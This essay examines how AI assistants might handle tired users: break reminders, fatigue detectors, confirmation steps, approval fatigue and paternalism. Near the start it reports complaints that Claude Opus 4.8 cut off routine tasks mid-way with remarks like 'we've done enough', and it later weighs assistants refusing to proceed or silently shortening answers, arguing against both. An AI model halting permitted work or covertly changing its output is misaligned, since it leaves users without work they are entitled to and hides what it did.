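It is unclear whether later models have stopped. Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its consumer apps. *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), from July, has no line about sleep or breaks, but it instructs Claude to care about the person's "mental and physical wellbeing" throughout a conversation, which could encourage such advice. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September, has no line about rest in its section on wellbeing, but it instructs Claude to avoid claims about the user's mental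 state, which Claude can't verify. That instruction would seem to rule out "You sound exhausted" but might still allow "get some rest."

Anthropic sometimes uses the system prompt to suppress a verbal habit. Both prompts tell Claude to avoid the word "honestly", which *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) describes as a hot fix for something that was either hard to train out or noticed too late. Neither prompt has a similar line about sleep, which could mean that Anthropic fixed that habit in training or left it alone. The published text can't settle this because it is incomplete. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) points out that Anthropic leaves out the blocks it adds for particular tools and features. Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompt for Claude Code, its coding tool, which a developer in a ten-hour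 session would probably be using.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that a related habit continued. AI Productivity's *Claude Keeps Cutting Off Conversations Mid-Task, Users Report* describes complaints that Claude Opus 4.8 stopped in the middle of routine jobs, such as formatting a document, with remarks like "we've done enough". This is worse than unwanted advice because the user also has to get the assistant to finish the work.

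### Reminders that run on a clock

In July 2026, Anthropic gave users a way to set reminders for themselves, which its *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes as "reminders of your own preferences". Users choose how much time with Claude in a day triggers a reminder, and can then stop, snooze it or dismiss it. They can also set quiet hours for particular days. If they open Claude during those hours, they see a reminder that they had set the time aside and have to click "Continue" to go on.

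A timed reminder doesn't depend on a guess about the user's state, so it can't wrongly tell someone that they seem tired. It can still go off at a useless moment or fail to go off when it should. According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, the reminder depends on total time with Claude during the day, which is different from time on task. Four half-hour sessions with long walks between them count the same as two hours without a pause. A developer who has worked for ten hours but spent only three of them with Claude would not get a reminder set for four hours.

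Users also have to turn the reminders on, and those who most need them may not realize they need them. The feature is in beta on the Free, Pro and Max plans and works on the web and in the desktop and mobile apps.

Since August 2025, OpenAI has used a pop-up in ChatGPT to ask users during long sessions whether it is a good time for a break. Users don't have to set anything up, so the reminder reaches people who would never have looked for a setting. But OpenAI chooses the timing, and it can't know whether a user has just taken a break.

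### Reminders required by law

Some governments now require timed reminders, but the rules are meant for companion chatbots. Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, a companion chatbot must remind users its operator knows are minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and are not talking to a human. The law excludes software used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. The reminder requirement therefore doesn't apply to an adult developer using a coding assistant, because of both the user's age and the software's purpose.

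In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a shorter interval of two hours for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The proposal covered adults as well as minors, but its focus on emotional interaction would exclude an ordinary coding tool.

Lawmakers chose these intervals with overuse and emotional dependence in mind. They are not evidence that people's judgment declines after two or three hours of work.

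### A detector that grants breaks

The networking company Cisco sells call centers a detector as part of its Webex software. The detector uses data about each call and the transcript to produce a "burnout" score when the call ends. If the score passes a threshold, the software offers the worker a one-minute break.

The score is relative to the worker's own baseline. The model needs at least 120 calls from the worker's last 30 active days to start, and Cisco retrains it every 15 days on the preceding 30 days. This keeps the model up to date, but a month of strain may become the new baseline. The model works only for voice calls in English. If two workers handle the same call, it attributes the whole transcript to one of them.

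Webex can stop new work from reaching a worker during a break, which a chat assistant usually can't do. According to Cisco's *Enhance wellbeing and engagement with automated wellness breaks*, a worker who accepts a break finishes the current call, and the software then holds back the next one for a minute. A reminder that let calls keep coming would be much easier to ignore. The employer has approved these breaks in advance, so they don't count against the worker's performance figures. Workers can also postpone a break or ask for one themselves.

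Cisco limits the breaks to one every 90 minutes and three per shift, so false alarms can take up at most three minutes, or about 0.6% of an eight-hour shift. Because that is so little time, the employer may not need a detector. It could schedule three one-minute breaks for everyone, which would also take three minutes. Cisco calls its short breaks "proven" to help, but its help pages cite no trial that compares them with scheduled ones.

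The employer, not the worker, decides whether to turn the detector on, and supervisors can see how many breaks each person took. Cisco tells employers not to use the scores to judge performance. It recommends but does not require that they tell workers about the feature, so workers may be monitored without their consent.

### Whether short breaks help

People feel better after a short break, but there is much less evidence that they do better work. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of experiments on breaks of ten minutes or less, covering 22 groups totalling 2,335 people. It compared people who took a particular kind of break with a control group. In the table, a positive number means that the break helped.

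| Outcome | Studies | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling energetic | 9 | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Feeling less fatigued | 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Performance, all tasks | 15 | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.37 |
| Performance, clerical tasks | 2 | 0.56 | 0.01 to 1.12 |
| Performance, creative tasks | 3 | 0.38 | 0.11 to 0.64 |
| Performance, cognitive tasks | 9 | −0.09 | −0.39 to 0.20 |

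Breaks reduce felt fatigue slightly, with an effect equivalent to an AUC of about 0.60. Some of that effect may come from expectation, since participants gave all the ratings of energy and fatigue themselves and knew whether they had rested. However, the controls in 12 of the 22 groups also had some kind of pause, which would make the benefit of a break look smaller than it is.

Albulescu and colleagues left out two extreme results. One was a reported reduction in fatigue of 13.43 standard deviations, which was sensible to exclude because no ten-minute break has an effect that large. The other was a performance gain of 3.85 standard deviations. Keeping it would have raised the average but also widened its interval, which would still have included zero.

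Checking a database change is most like the cognitive tasks, which included mental arithmetic, memory tests and a rail-control simulation. Breaks had no detectable benefit on these tasks. But three of the nine results came from one set of memory experiments in which the "break" lasted eight to ten seconds. These results can't show what ten minutes away from the screen would do for a developer.

Performance improved more with longer breaks, by about 0.07 standard deviations per extra minute, and Albulescu and colleagues suggest that demanding work may require more than ten minutes of recovery. That is plausible, but the shortest breaks were all in laboratory memory tests and the ten-minute breaks were all in workplaces, so the trend may come from the task or setting rather than the length of the break. The analysis also included no breaks longer than ten minutes, so it can't show whether they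 work.

Other studies also found that people felt less tired after breaks, but did not show that they made fewer mistakes. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes office staff who felt less tired in the hour after a short break, and a randomized study in which surgeons who paused several times during a three-hour operation felt less tired at the end. The Swedish nurses' decisions hardly changed after a break.

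A designer can therefore justify break reminders as a way to make long sessions more pleasant, but there is little evidence so far that they protect the database. They could even backfire if the developer comes back from a short walk feeling alert and approves the change with more confidence but no more care. And if the developer has slept too little for two weeks, a ten-minute break won't make up for the lost sleep.

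### Whether people act on a reminder

A reminder can only help if it changes what people do. Online gambling companies have tested this on a very large scale by interrupting long sessions with pop-up messages.

Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a slot-machine website that began showing a pop-up after 1,000 games in a row. Among sessions that got that far, the message increased the share that ended there roughly ninefold, from about 0.1% to about 1%, but 99% still continued. Auer and Griffiths (2015) then compared a plain message with a longer one that told players that few people play so many games and mentioned common mistaken beliefs about gambling. The longer message doubled the share who stopped at once, but only from 0.67% to 1.39%.

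If developers responded to a break reminder as these players did, the reminder would have almost no effect on average, even if the breaks themselves helped. With 1.39% of people stopping and each gaining 0.16 standard deviations, the average gain across everyone who saw the message would be about 0.002 standard deviations.

Gamblers are an extreme case, since someone 1,000 games into a session has strong reasons to continue. A developer might welcome an excuse to get up, although a developer who is one bug away from finishing also has a strong reason to continue. The studies counted only players who stopped immediately, so they may have missed some who stopped a little later because of the message.

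Warnings in truck cabs have done much better. Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied commercial drivers whose cabs had a camera-based system that detected signs of fatigue, such as long eye closures. They compared three setups: one only recorded these events, one also warned the driver at once, and one warned the driver and alerted the company.

Drivers had 66% fewer fatigue events when the system warned only them than when it recorded silently. When it also alerted their company, they had 95% fewer events than under silent recording, and about 85% fewer than with the driver warning alone.

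These figures count events the system detected, not crashes, and drivers who knew their employer would hear about each event had a reason to behave differently in front of the camera. The pattern still makes sense, because the company can call the driver, arrange a stop or change the next day's schedule, while a pop-up leaves the decision to someone who has already decided to keep going.

The results don't transfer easily to an assistant. An alarm in a cab can rouse a driver whose eyes are closing, and both the driver and the company can see why it is useful. A message about fatigue in a chat window is based on much weaker evidence, and to follow it, a person who is awake has to give up something they want to finish. Copying the alerts to an employer would also share guesses about a worker's state, which raises problems of privacy and paternalism.

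### Choosing the moment to interrupt

A designer can improve the timing of break reminders without knowing whether the user is tired. In the middle of a task, a developer who is tracing which programs still read a column may be holding four file names and a half-formed theory in their head. An interruption can make them forget these, and recovering them takes time. Once the subtask is finished, they no longer need most of those details.

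Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interrupting people during a task with interrupting them between tasks. Interruptions during a task made it take 3% to 27% longer and led to twice as many errors, and people found them 31% to 106% more annoying. A badly timed break reminder could cause the kind of mistake it is meant to prevent.

In *Optimizing for Happiness and Productivity* (2020), Kaur, Williams and colleagues at Microsoft tried to identify good moments for breaks automatically. For three weeks, software on 25 employees' computers recorded their typing, mouse use and open windows, and used a webcam to estimate their facial expressions and heart rate. The employees listed their tasks each morning and rated their progress, mood and productivity every hour. The researchers used this data to train models to predict a combined score for how well a person's work was going and how they felt.

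During the fourth week, the software compared the predicted scores for carrying on, switching tasks and taking a break. It suggested the option with the highest score, but made no suggestion if that option was carrying on. Over three days, people judged 77% of the break suggestions well timed. In a comparison group, the software suggested breaks almost at random, and people still judged 60.6% of them well timed.

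The 60.6% is the more useful number for a designer. Most of the approval came without any model of the user, perhaps because an office worker can nearly always use a break. Modeling the user with a webcam, three weeks of recording and hourly questionnaires raised approval by about 16 percentage points.

Even that gain is uncertain. Only 11 people used the model's suggestions and eight used the near-random ones. If they answered every suggestion, the first group gave about 185 ratings and the second about 96, and ratings from the same person tend to be alike. The researchers also put the ten employees with the least data in the comparison group, rather than assigning people at random. They had designed that group mainly to check that people weren't giving high ratings because the software was new.

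The definition of "well timed" was generous too. Kaur and colleagues counted a reminder as a success even if the person answered that it was time for a break but they couldn't take one right away, or that they had just taken one. Reminders to take a break they have just taken are what make people turn reminders off. The study also did not measure whether anyone was tired or whether the breaks improved their work.

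A work assistant can detect the end of a subtask with much less surveillance, because it takes part in the work. It can tell when the tests pass or when the developer saves a finished change, and hold a reminder until then. Webex similarly offers breaks only between calls. The assistant also often works alone for ten minutes while the developer waits, and a break during that time takes almost no time away from their work.

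The database change needs different timing, however, because a reminder at the end of that subtask would arrive after the developer had approved the deletion. Any suggestion to rest has to come before the assistant shows the developer the approval request.

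## Changing the assistant's behavior when the user may be tired

A break reminder does not help a user who keeps working, but an assistant can still change how it presents its work, when it asks for decisions and what it requires before it acts. The options below are ordered from least to most intrusive, with rough estimates of their downsides.

| Response | How it could help | Cost to an alert user | Typical failure |
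|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers, decision first | The user reads the choice before their attention drifts | Seconds, to ask for the rest | The answer omits a caveat that mattered |
| Summary of what is settled and what is open | The user doesn't have to scroll back or remember | Under a minute of reading | The summary lists a guess as settled |
| Questions in batches | Fewer interruptions | Some work waits for answers | The user replies "yes to all" |
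| Hard choices moved to the next session | The user decides after resting | Hours of delay | By morning nobody remembers the reasons |
| Confirmation step before an irreversible action | The user looks at the target again | Seconds | The step becomes a reflex |
| Approval by a second person | Someone fresher reads the change | A colleague's time, plus the wait | Each person assumes the other checked |
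| Refusing to proceed | The action doesn't happen | The work stops | The user runs the command by hand, with no check at all |

Under the cost rule for alarms, the assistant should make the first three changes for everyone if they work, and no detector described so far could justify refusing to help only because the user seems tired. Refusing is also dangerous in an emergency, when an exhausted engineer may be the only person available to restart a failed server.

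When an assistant detects fatigue, it could suggest postponing decisions that can safely wait, such as how to organize a new database. It should save the options and the arguments for each so that the developer doesn't have to reconstruct them the next morning. Waiting may not help a developer who has had too little sleep for two weeks, since they may be just as tired the next day.

A second person helps only if they examine the change itself, not just the first person's description of it. Software can encourage this. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* describes an arrangement in which nurses on a neonatal ward entered medication orders and the software showed its warnings to the doctor who countersigned the orders. A coding assistant could show its warnings to the colleague reviewing the change, who has not spent ten hours looking at them.

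### Prototypes and proposals

*RecalibrateGPT* (Wani, 2026) describes software with five buttons that act on a whole conversation. One produces a version of the summary, listing the established facts, the open questions and a next step. Another compares the latest answer with the user's original goal and steers the conversation back to it. Users press the buttons themselves, and the software doesn't detect fatigue. By "AI fatigue" Wani means four frustrations with chat software: retyping instructions, searching long answers, not knowing what to choose, and watching the conversation drift.

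Twelve experienced users looked at five pairs of mock screens about a new diabetes diagnosis, each showing an ordinary chat next to the redesigned version. On a 7-point scale, they rated the workload at 5.4 for the ordinary chat and 2.7 for the redesign. All of them found the redesign less tiring.

This result doesn't show that the buttons help tired people. Nobody measured whether the participants were tired, and the session took only about 35 minutes. They judged screens rather than doing a task, so the ratings reflect how demanding each screen looked. Seeing both versions side by side probably made it obvious which was new, and the same 12 people had supplied the complaints that shaped the new version. The study also didn't count mistakes, and a person can find a summary easy to read and still miss an error in it. Wani presents the result only as a sign that the idea is feasible.

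Even a real drop in workload would justify detecting fatigue only if the summary helped tired users but hindered alert ones. Finding that out would require testing both groups with both versions.

*AdaptAI* (Gadhvi, Petkar et al., 2025) describes a much more intrusive system. A wearable camera takes a picture every five seconds, a microphone records speech, and a chest strap or watch measures the heartbeat. The software drafts emails, suggests short breaks and adopts a more encouraging tone when the heart data indicate stress. It checks every 15 minutes whether to make a suggestion, but withholds suggestions during meetings. It measures stress by how much the time between heartbeats varies and uses the same cutoffs for everyone, so a person whose heartbeat naturally varies little would always be classed as stressed.

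Fifteen people did four tasks without AdaptAI and then the same tasks with it. Their average stress rating fell from 3.16 to 2.72 on a five-point scale. But everyone had already practiced the tasks before using AdaptAI, which could explain the drop. The tasks lasted 5 to 15 minutes each, and the researchers measured stress and workload, not fatigue. The study gives no evidence that an encouraging tone helps people catch errors, though such a tone might make a long evening more pleasant.

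Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze to Guidance*, used smart glasses to record where people looked while reading. A language model then identified likely points of difficulty, and an assistant talked the reader through them. The 36 people in the analysis recalled 96.3% of the facts tested, compared with 88.9% when the assistant had only the text, a gain of about a fifth of a fact per three-fact passage. Workload was not significantly lower, and tests of deeper understanding showed no clear gain.

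The system sometimes mistook rereading for confusion, although one participant said the reread passages were "the parts I understood the best". A developer who rereads a risky change at six in the evening could also look confused, even though an assistant should encourage that rereading. In early trials, the system offered help while people were reading. It often interrupted at bad moments and frustrated people even when its guess was right, so Danry and colleagues moved the help to the end of each passage.

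Researchers have also connected language models to EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, but these systems try to detect states other than fatigue. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes one that uses 64 channels to estimate whether a person is satisfied with a generated image, and adjusts the output accordingly. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) tries to detect mental workload and agreement with what the assistant does.

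Other designs exist only as proposals. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) proposes combining EEG and eye tracking to sort users into five states of attention. When attention drops, the assistant would shorten its paragraphs and try humor or an unexpected question. When the user is overloaded, it would switch to brief summaries and encourage a break. Zhang plans to train the detector on data from ten students, who would do a different task for each state, such as copying the same sentence repeatedly to make their attention drop. The detector could then learn to recognize copying instead of inattention, although self-ratings and expert review would correct some of the labels.

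*Toward Neurodivergent-Aware Productivity* (Deshmukh, 2025) proposes a voice assistant for professionals with ADHD. It would monitor tab switching and idle time on the user's own device, and the user could pause it or turn it off. In a survey of about 25 people with ADHD, several preferred help that responds to their behavior over help that runs on a timer. This preference supports detection for people who find fixed reminders useless, but it doesn't show that the detector would be accurate.

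### Confirmation steps that make people think

Confirmation steps have much better evidence, mostly from hospitals, where staff sometimes enter an order in the wrong patient's record. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 4,028 staff to one of two checks or to none, and analyzed 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one check displayed the patient's name, gender and age and required a single click, while the other blocked the order screen until the person typed the patient's initials, gender and age. The single-click check reduced the odds of an apparent wrong-patient order by 16%, and the typing check reduced them by 40%.

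Typing can catch an error that a click can't, because people may type what they have in mind. A doctor who means to treat Ann Smith but has Maria Lopez's record open will type Smith's initials, which don't match the record, and the software will stop the order. If the doctor copies the initials from the screen, they will match the open record and the check will miss the error.

Typing the name of a database column has the same weakness if the name appears in the approval request. It would be better for the assistant to ask the developer to state the expected result before showing the real one. For example, the assistant could ask how many programs still read the column, then search the code. If the developer answers "none" and the search finds two, they are likely to notice the mismatch even when tired. No one seems to have published a trial of this in a coding assistant.

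The hospital checks also took time. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near misses fell 35% during an eight-week project that required staff to retype patient details. It puts the added time at 6.2 seconds per session, or 4.0 for people who knew the system well, and gives 6.6 seconds for the trial by Adelman and colleagues. If one session in 1,000 would otherwise go wrong and retyping prevented 40% of those errors, then at 6.6 seconds per session staff would spend about 4.6 hours typing for every error prevented. That time is easy to justify when the error could give someone the wrong drug.

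The trial by Adelman and colleagues counted orders that someone promptly withdrew and re-entered for another patient. In the validation phase, about 76% of these events were real wrong-patient orders, so the measure is reasonably good at identifying errors that people noticed, but it misses those that nobody noticed. If tired staff notice fewer of their own mistakes, the measure would make them look safer than they are. The published results also don't compare tired staff with rested ones.

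A well-designed display may achieve some of the same benefit without requiring a response from the user. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 40% lower odds of retract-and-reorder events in a children's hospital system when the record included the patient's photo. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covers more than 2.5 million orders, also links photos to fewer errors, with no added time for staff. Neither study assigned photos at random, so patients with photos may have differed in other ways. For a developer, the equivalent would be a prominent label showing that a command will run on the live database.

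### When confirmation becomes automatic

Confirmation steps are also prone to alarm fatigue. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested security dialogs that temporarily blocked the risky option to direct attention to the important text. After many repetitions, people who saw these dialogs were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw ordinary ones.

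A follow-up by most of the same researchers, *Harder to Ignore?*, compared people who had seen the dialog many times with people who had seen it only a few times. Heavy repetition of an ordinary dialog cut the share who responded to a change in the text to about a third. Repetition caused no such drop with the two designs that forced people to interact with the text. This fits the hospital trial, where typing details worked better than clicking past them.

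Users of a coding assistant with a plain "approve" button approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic test that Hyrax describes, in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89%, and its performance didn't fall as the session went on.

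Anthropic used these results to justify letting the classifier replace most manual approvals, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The drop from 17% to 5% is still large. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue", but the cause may be repetition rather than tiredness. A rested developer could click through 50 prompts in a morning. If repetition is the cause, a break might not help much, and a fatigue detector would intervene hours too late.

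Adding confirmation steps when the user seems tired could make matters worse, because the habit of ignoring one message can spread to others. In an online experiment, people who were used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a new security warning. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and the researchers attributed it to learned habit, not fatigue.

An assistant should keep confirmation prompts for rare actions that are hard to undo, and make those prompts look different from its routine ones. Grouping small decisions may also help. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans more carefully than individual commands. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is only a rough sign of attention.

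### The hidden cost of adapting silently

If an assistant simplifies its answers without mentioning fatigue, users who don't notice the change won't be offended by it, but they also can't correct it. With the weaker detector from the earlier example, five in six alarms are false, so most of the simplified answers would go to users who aren't tired.

A shortened answer may leave out what the user needs. For example, a developer asks whether it is safe to delete a database column, and the assistant replies that all the tests pass but omits that they don't cover an older billing program. The developer has no reason to ask about that gap.

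Simplifying answers without telling the user can also make fatigue detection less accurate. If the assistant counts repeated questions as a sign of fatigue, a short answer that leaves out a needed detail will lead to a follow-up question, which raises the fatigue score and makes the next answer even shorter.

The assistant might also take over more of the work, choosing defaults and fixing problems itself. This would be riskier if tired people checked its work less, but experiments on sleep loss don't clearly show that they do. In one experiment, 32 engineering students used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 7 of the 16 students working by day followed it, compared with 1 of the 16 who had been awake for more than 20 hours. Students also spent longer checking the aid at night than by day.

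*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) also found no increase in overreliance. In the study, 36 service members searched sonar images with software that marked possible targets. After a night awake, they found 78% of the targets, compared with 79% when alert, and accepted no more of the software's false cues. But their confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy. The chance that they were more confident in a correct decision than in a wrong one fell from 75% to 70%. Practice may have hidden some decline, and no tired participant searched without the software, so the study can't show whether the software protected them.

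Time pressure may be a bigger problem than fatigue. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested 129 people and found they relied more on a face-recognition system when they had less time. A developer trying to finish before going home may be both rushed and tired.

It is also unclear whether tired people find it harder to take over work that software has been doing. The students with the more automated aid had more trouble at night when they had to diagnose faults on their own again, but *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports no effect of fatigue on the return to manual work.

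The participants knew what the software was doing, so these results don't show that an assistant can safely take over decisions without telling the user. The researchers had even warned the students to check the aid's diagnoses. Someone who doesn't know the assistant has started making more of the decisions has no reason to check them more carefully. The assistant should therefore label a shortened answer, link to the full version, keep every warning in the short one, and list any decisions it made on the user's behalf.

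## Consent, paternalism and employers' access to the data

An assistant that acts on a guess about someone's tiredness interferes, at least slightly, with how an adult has chosen to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* classes such interference as paternalistic when it limits the person's liberty or autonomy, happens without their consent, and is done only for their own good.

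By this definition, a break reminder is barely paternalistic, because the user can dismiss it. Shortening the assistant's answers without telling the user fits the definition much better. The entry counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference, and users can't consent to a change they don't know about. Shortening answers without notice is therefore harder to justify than a reminder, even though it disrupts the user less.

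### The argument for stepping in

The usual defense of stepping in is soft paternalism, which allows interference with a choice only when the person's capacity to choose is impaired or in doubt. John Stuart Mill's example is a person about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If there is no way to warn them, a soft paternalist would hold them back long enough to find out whether they know about the damage. If they know and still want to cross, a soft paternalist has to let them, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop them.

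For long work sessions, the argument is that fatigue impairs the judgment people use to decide whether to keep working, and that the assistant can tell when this has happened. On this view, the assistant may then check with the person, because doing so only makes sure that they mean to keep working.

A drop in performance is not enough to show that a tired user's judgment is impaired in the way soft paternalism requires. Soft paternalism, as Arneson describes it in *Paternalism* (1998), applies only to actions that the person did not choose "in a substantially voluntary way". A developer whose reactions have slowed a little still knows what they are doing and why. The evidence that fatigue damages this kind of judgment comes from people short of sleep, who stopped noticing their own decline. Nobody has shown a comparable effect in someone who slept well and is ten hours into the day.

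The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who developed soft paternalism most fully, held that the riskier and less reversible a choice is, the more fully voluntary it has to be. Moderate impairment could therefore be a good reason to question a user's decision to delete a database column, but not a decision to spend another hour renaming variables.

### What the assistant knows

The onlooker at the bridge can see the damage and is unsure only about what the walker knows. Similarly, an assistant can see that the command is irreversible and that an older program still reads the column, but it can't see the developer's state. In the earlier example, most alarms from both detectors were false.

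The assistant should talk about the work. If it says "Two programs still read this column," it gives the developer something to check and implies nothing about them. If it says "You seem tired," it is probably wrong, and even if it is right, it hasn't told the developer about the two programs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this worry. If paternalism does more good than harm only in rare cases, and people can't tell which cases those are, a rule that permits it will do more harm than good overall.

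Some philosophers also count being respected as an independent agent as part of a person's good, so on their view an unwanted intervention does harm even when it takes no time. The rule for when to raise an alarm can include this harm. Suppose the 3-minute check from the earlier example came with a remark that the developer seems tired, and developers would give up five minutes of work to avoid hearing it. An alert developer then loses 8 minutes instead of 3, and a tired one gains 7 instead of 12, so the required probability that the developer is tired rises from 20% to 8/15, or 53%. Neither detector comes close to that probability. A check that everyone gets before every deletion avoids this harm because it involves no judgment about the person.

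### Whether a check stays a check

According to the encyclopedia, Feinberg holds that others may give a person information or point out a flaw in their reasoning, but must then respect the voluntary choice that follows. This works at the bridge because a warning immediately tells the person what they didn't know, but telling people that they are tired doesn't make them less tired. If the developer's judgment was too impaired at 6:00 for a choice to count as voluntary, it is still too impaired when they say "yes" at 6:01. Taken strictly, the argument would let the assistant make the developer wait until after a night's sleep, which would override their choice rather than check that it was voluntary.

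A better check avoids this problem by testing the judgment in doubt. A developer who can say how many programs still read the column has shown that they understand this decision, however tired they are, and the assistant should go ahead. If the answer is wrong, the assistant can show the search results and ask again, which Feinberg allows.

### Good reasons to work tired

Many people who work while tired know they are tired. A parent may only have the hours after the children's bedtime, and a freelancer may prefer one exhausting Thursday to losing the weekend. The encyclopedia distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects the means people choose to reach their own ends, from strong paternalism, which corrects the ends. An assistant that points out that a tired edit may break the build, and so take up the freelancer's weekend anyway, is addressing the means. It has no standing to decide that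 sleep matters more than the weekend, because that would be correcting the freelancer's ends.

Among the main objections to hard paternalism, Pope lists the "best judge" argument, which holds that people know their own situation better than an outsider does. This argument applies only partly to fatigue. Users know far more than the assistant about their deadlines, their families and how much a mistake would matter to them, but they may know less than they think about how well they are working. An assistant can respect what users know about their circumstances and still give them facts about the work, such as "the last three changes failed their tests".

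Preventing harm to other people is a separate reason to step in, and it isn't paternalistic. If a tired doctor might hurt a patient, a check is justified because it protects the patient. The same is largely true of the developer, because a careless deletion would mainly harm the company that owns the database and the customers whose records it holds. The company may require a second person to review such a change without claiming to know what is good for the developer.

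Protecting third parties justifies safeguards on dangerous actions, but not advice about bedtime. Those safeguards are justified at any hour, because customers lose the same records whether the person who deleted them was tired or careless. A designer who can defend a fatigue feature only as protection for third parties probably needs a stricter approval process instead.

### Rules that users set in advance

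If a user consents, the second condition for paternalism is not met, and users can consent while they are rested. The developer might tell the assistant one morning, "After ten at night, don't let me change the live database." Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

The difficulty comes when the developer wants to cancel the rule at eleven that night. The developer was rested when setting it and foresaw this moment. But by eleven the developer may know something new, such as that a fault is corrupting customers' records, and will have to live with the consequences.

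Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judging people's choices by a standard within their own outlook, including that of their "true" or "ideal" self, from judging them by a wholly external standard. By the internal standard, the better choice is the one that serves what the developer cares about, whether they made it earlier while rested or are making it now. If the developer made the rule to protect the data and now has to change the database to stop the corruption, breaking the rule serves its purpose. This doesn't hold if the developer just wants to be finished, because the rule was made for that situation.

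The assistant should follow the user's earlier preferences in situations the user foresaw, and their current preferences when something important has changed. It often can't distinguish the two cases, because a tired person can sincerely describe an ordinary deadline as an emergency.

A delay suits this uncertainty better than a lock does. In an invented example, users would still endorse 50 of their 100 cancellations the next morning. For each of those 50, locking the database from 11 p.m. to 8 a.m. makes them wait nine hours, while a delay makes them wait 15 minutes. The lock stops all of the other 50, and the delay leads users to drop 30% of them. The lock therefore wastes an extra 437.5 hours and prevents 35 more regretted actions, so it does better than the delay only if a regretted action sets users back more than 12.5 hours on average.

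Deleting a column in a live database could do that much damage, but a badly organized function would not. The example also assumes nobody gets around the lock by running the command by hand. Locks make sense for a few very destructive commands on systems that offer no other way to run them.

A delay gives an impulse time to pass, but it doesn't relieve fatigue, and the developer is slightly more tired at 11:15 than at 11:00. The assistant should use the time, for example to make a backup or to ask a colleague on duty to look at the change. That colleague could also waive the delay if the emergency is real.

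The user should choose the length of the delay and the exceptions when setting the rule. If someone sets a rule at two in the morning after a blunder, that is also a tired person's decision, so the assistant should ask about it again the next day. It should also check every month or so, since a developer who moves to night shifts, for example, will no longer want a ten o'clock limit.

Anthropic describes Claude's quiet hours as "light friction" and not "a hard lock", so users can always override the limits they set earlier. This is a sensible default for millions of users whom Anthropic doesn't know personally, but it offers little to someone who wants help sticking to those limits.

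### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", and also to give weight to their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". In an example close to that of the tired developer, a user says that their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, and Claude "might notice this stress and consider whether to address it". That leaves Claude free to mention the stress or just work on the code. The concern about being "dishonest" is a reason not to hide a change in how Claude answers.

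Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be more careful with instructions that loosen its default behavior than with instructions that make it more cautious. They are discussing how far to trust what users claim about themselves, but the same asymmetry would suit rules set in advance. An assistant could accept a new restriction at once and consider a request to cancel it more carefully.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 29, 2026) announces a version built around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes agency as people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

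In the passage most relevant to fatigue, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". In the example of an angry email, GPT may point out that the user might regret sending it, but should not treat its forecast of what the user will decide "as a decision the user has already made".

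By that standard, GPT could suggest that the developer reread the change in the morning, but it could not hold the change back on the assumption that a rested developer would agree. A rule the developer set in advance is different, because the developer actually made that decision.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool" and aimed to maximize users' autonomy. The next year's version says more about helping people reflect, though Mowshowitz finds the two similar in practice.

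OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a principle from September 2025 that the assistant should minimize and disclose irreversible actions. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI lets users override this principle in the new version, whereas previously nobody could. This gives a tired user more power to do damage. For example, a developer who is sick of warnings could tell GPT to stop giving them, though users may already have had much the same power in practice.

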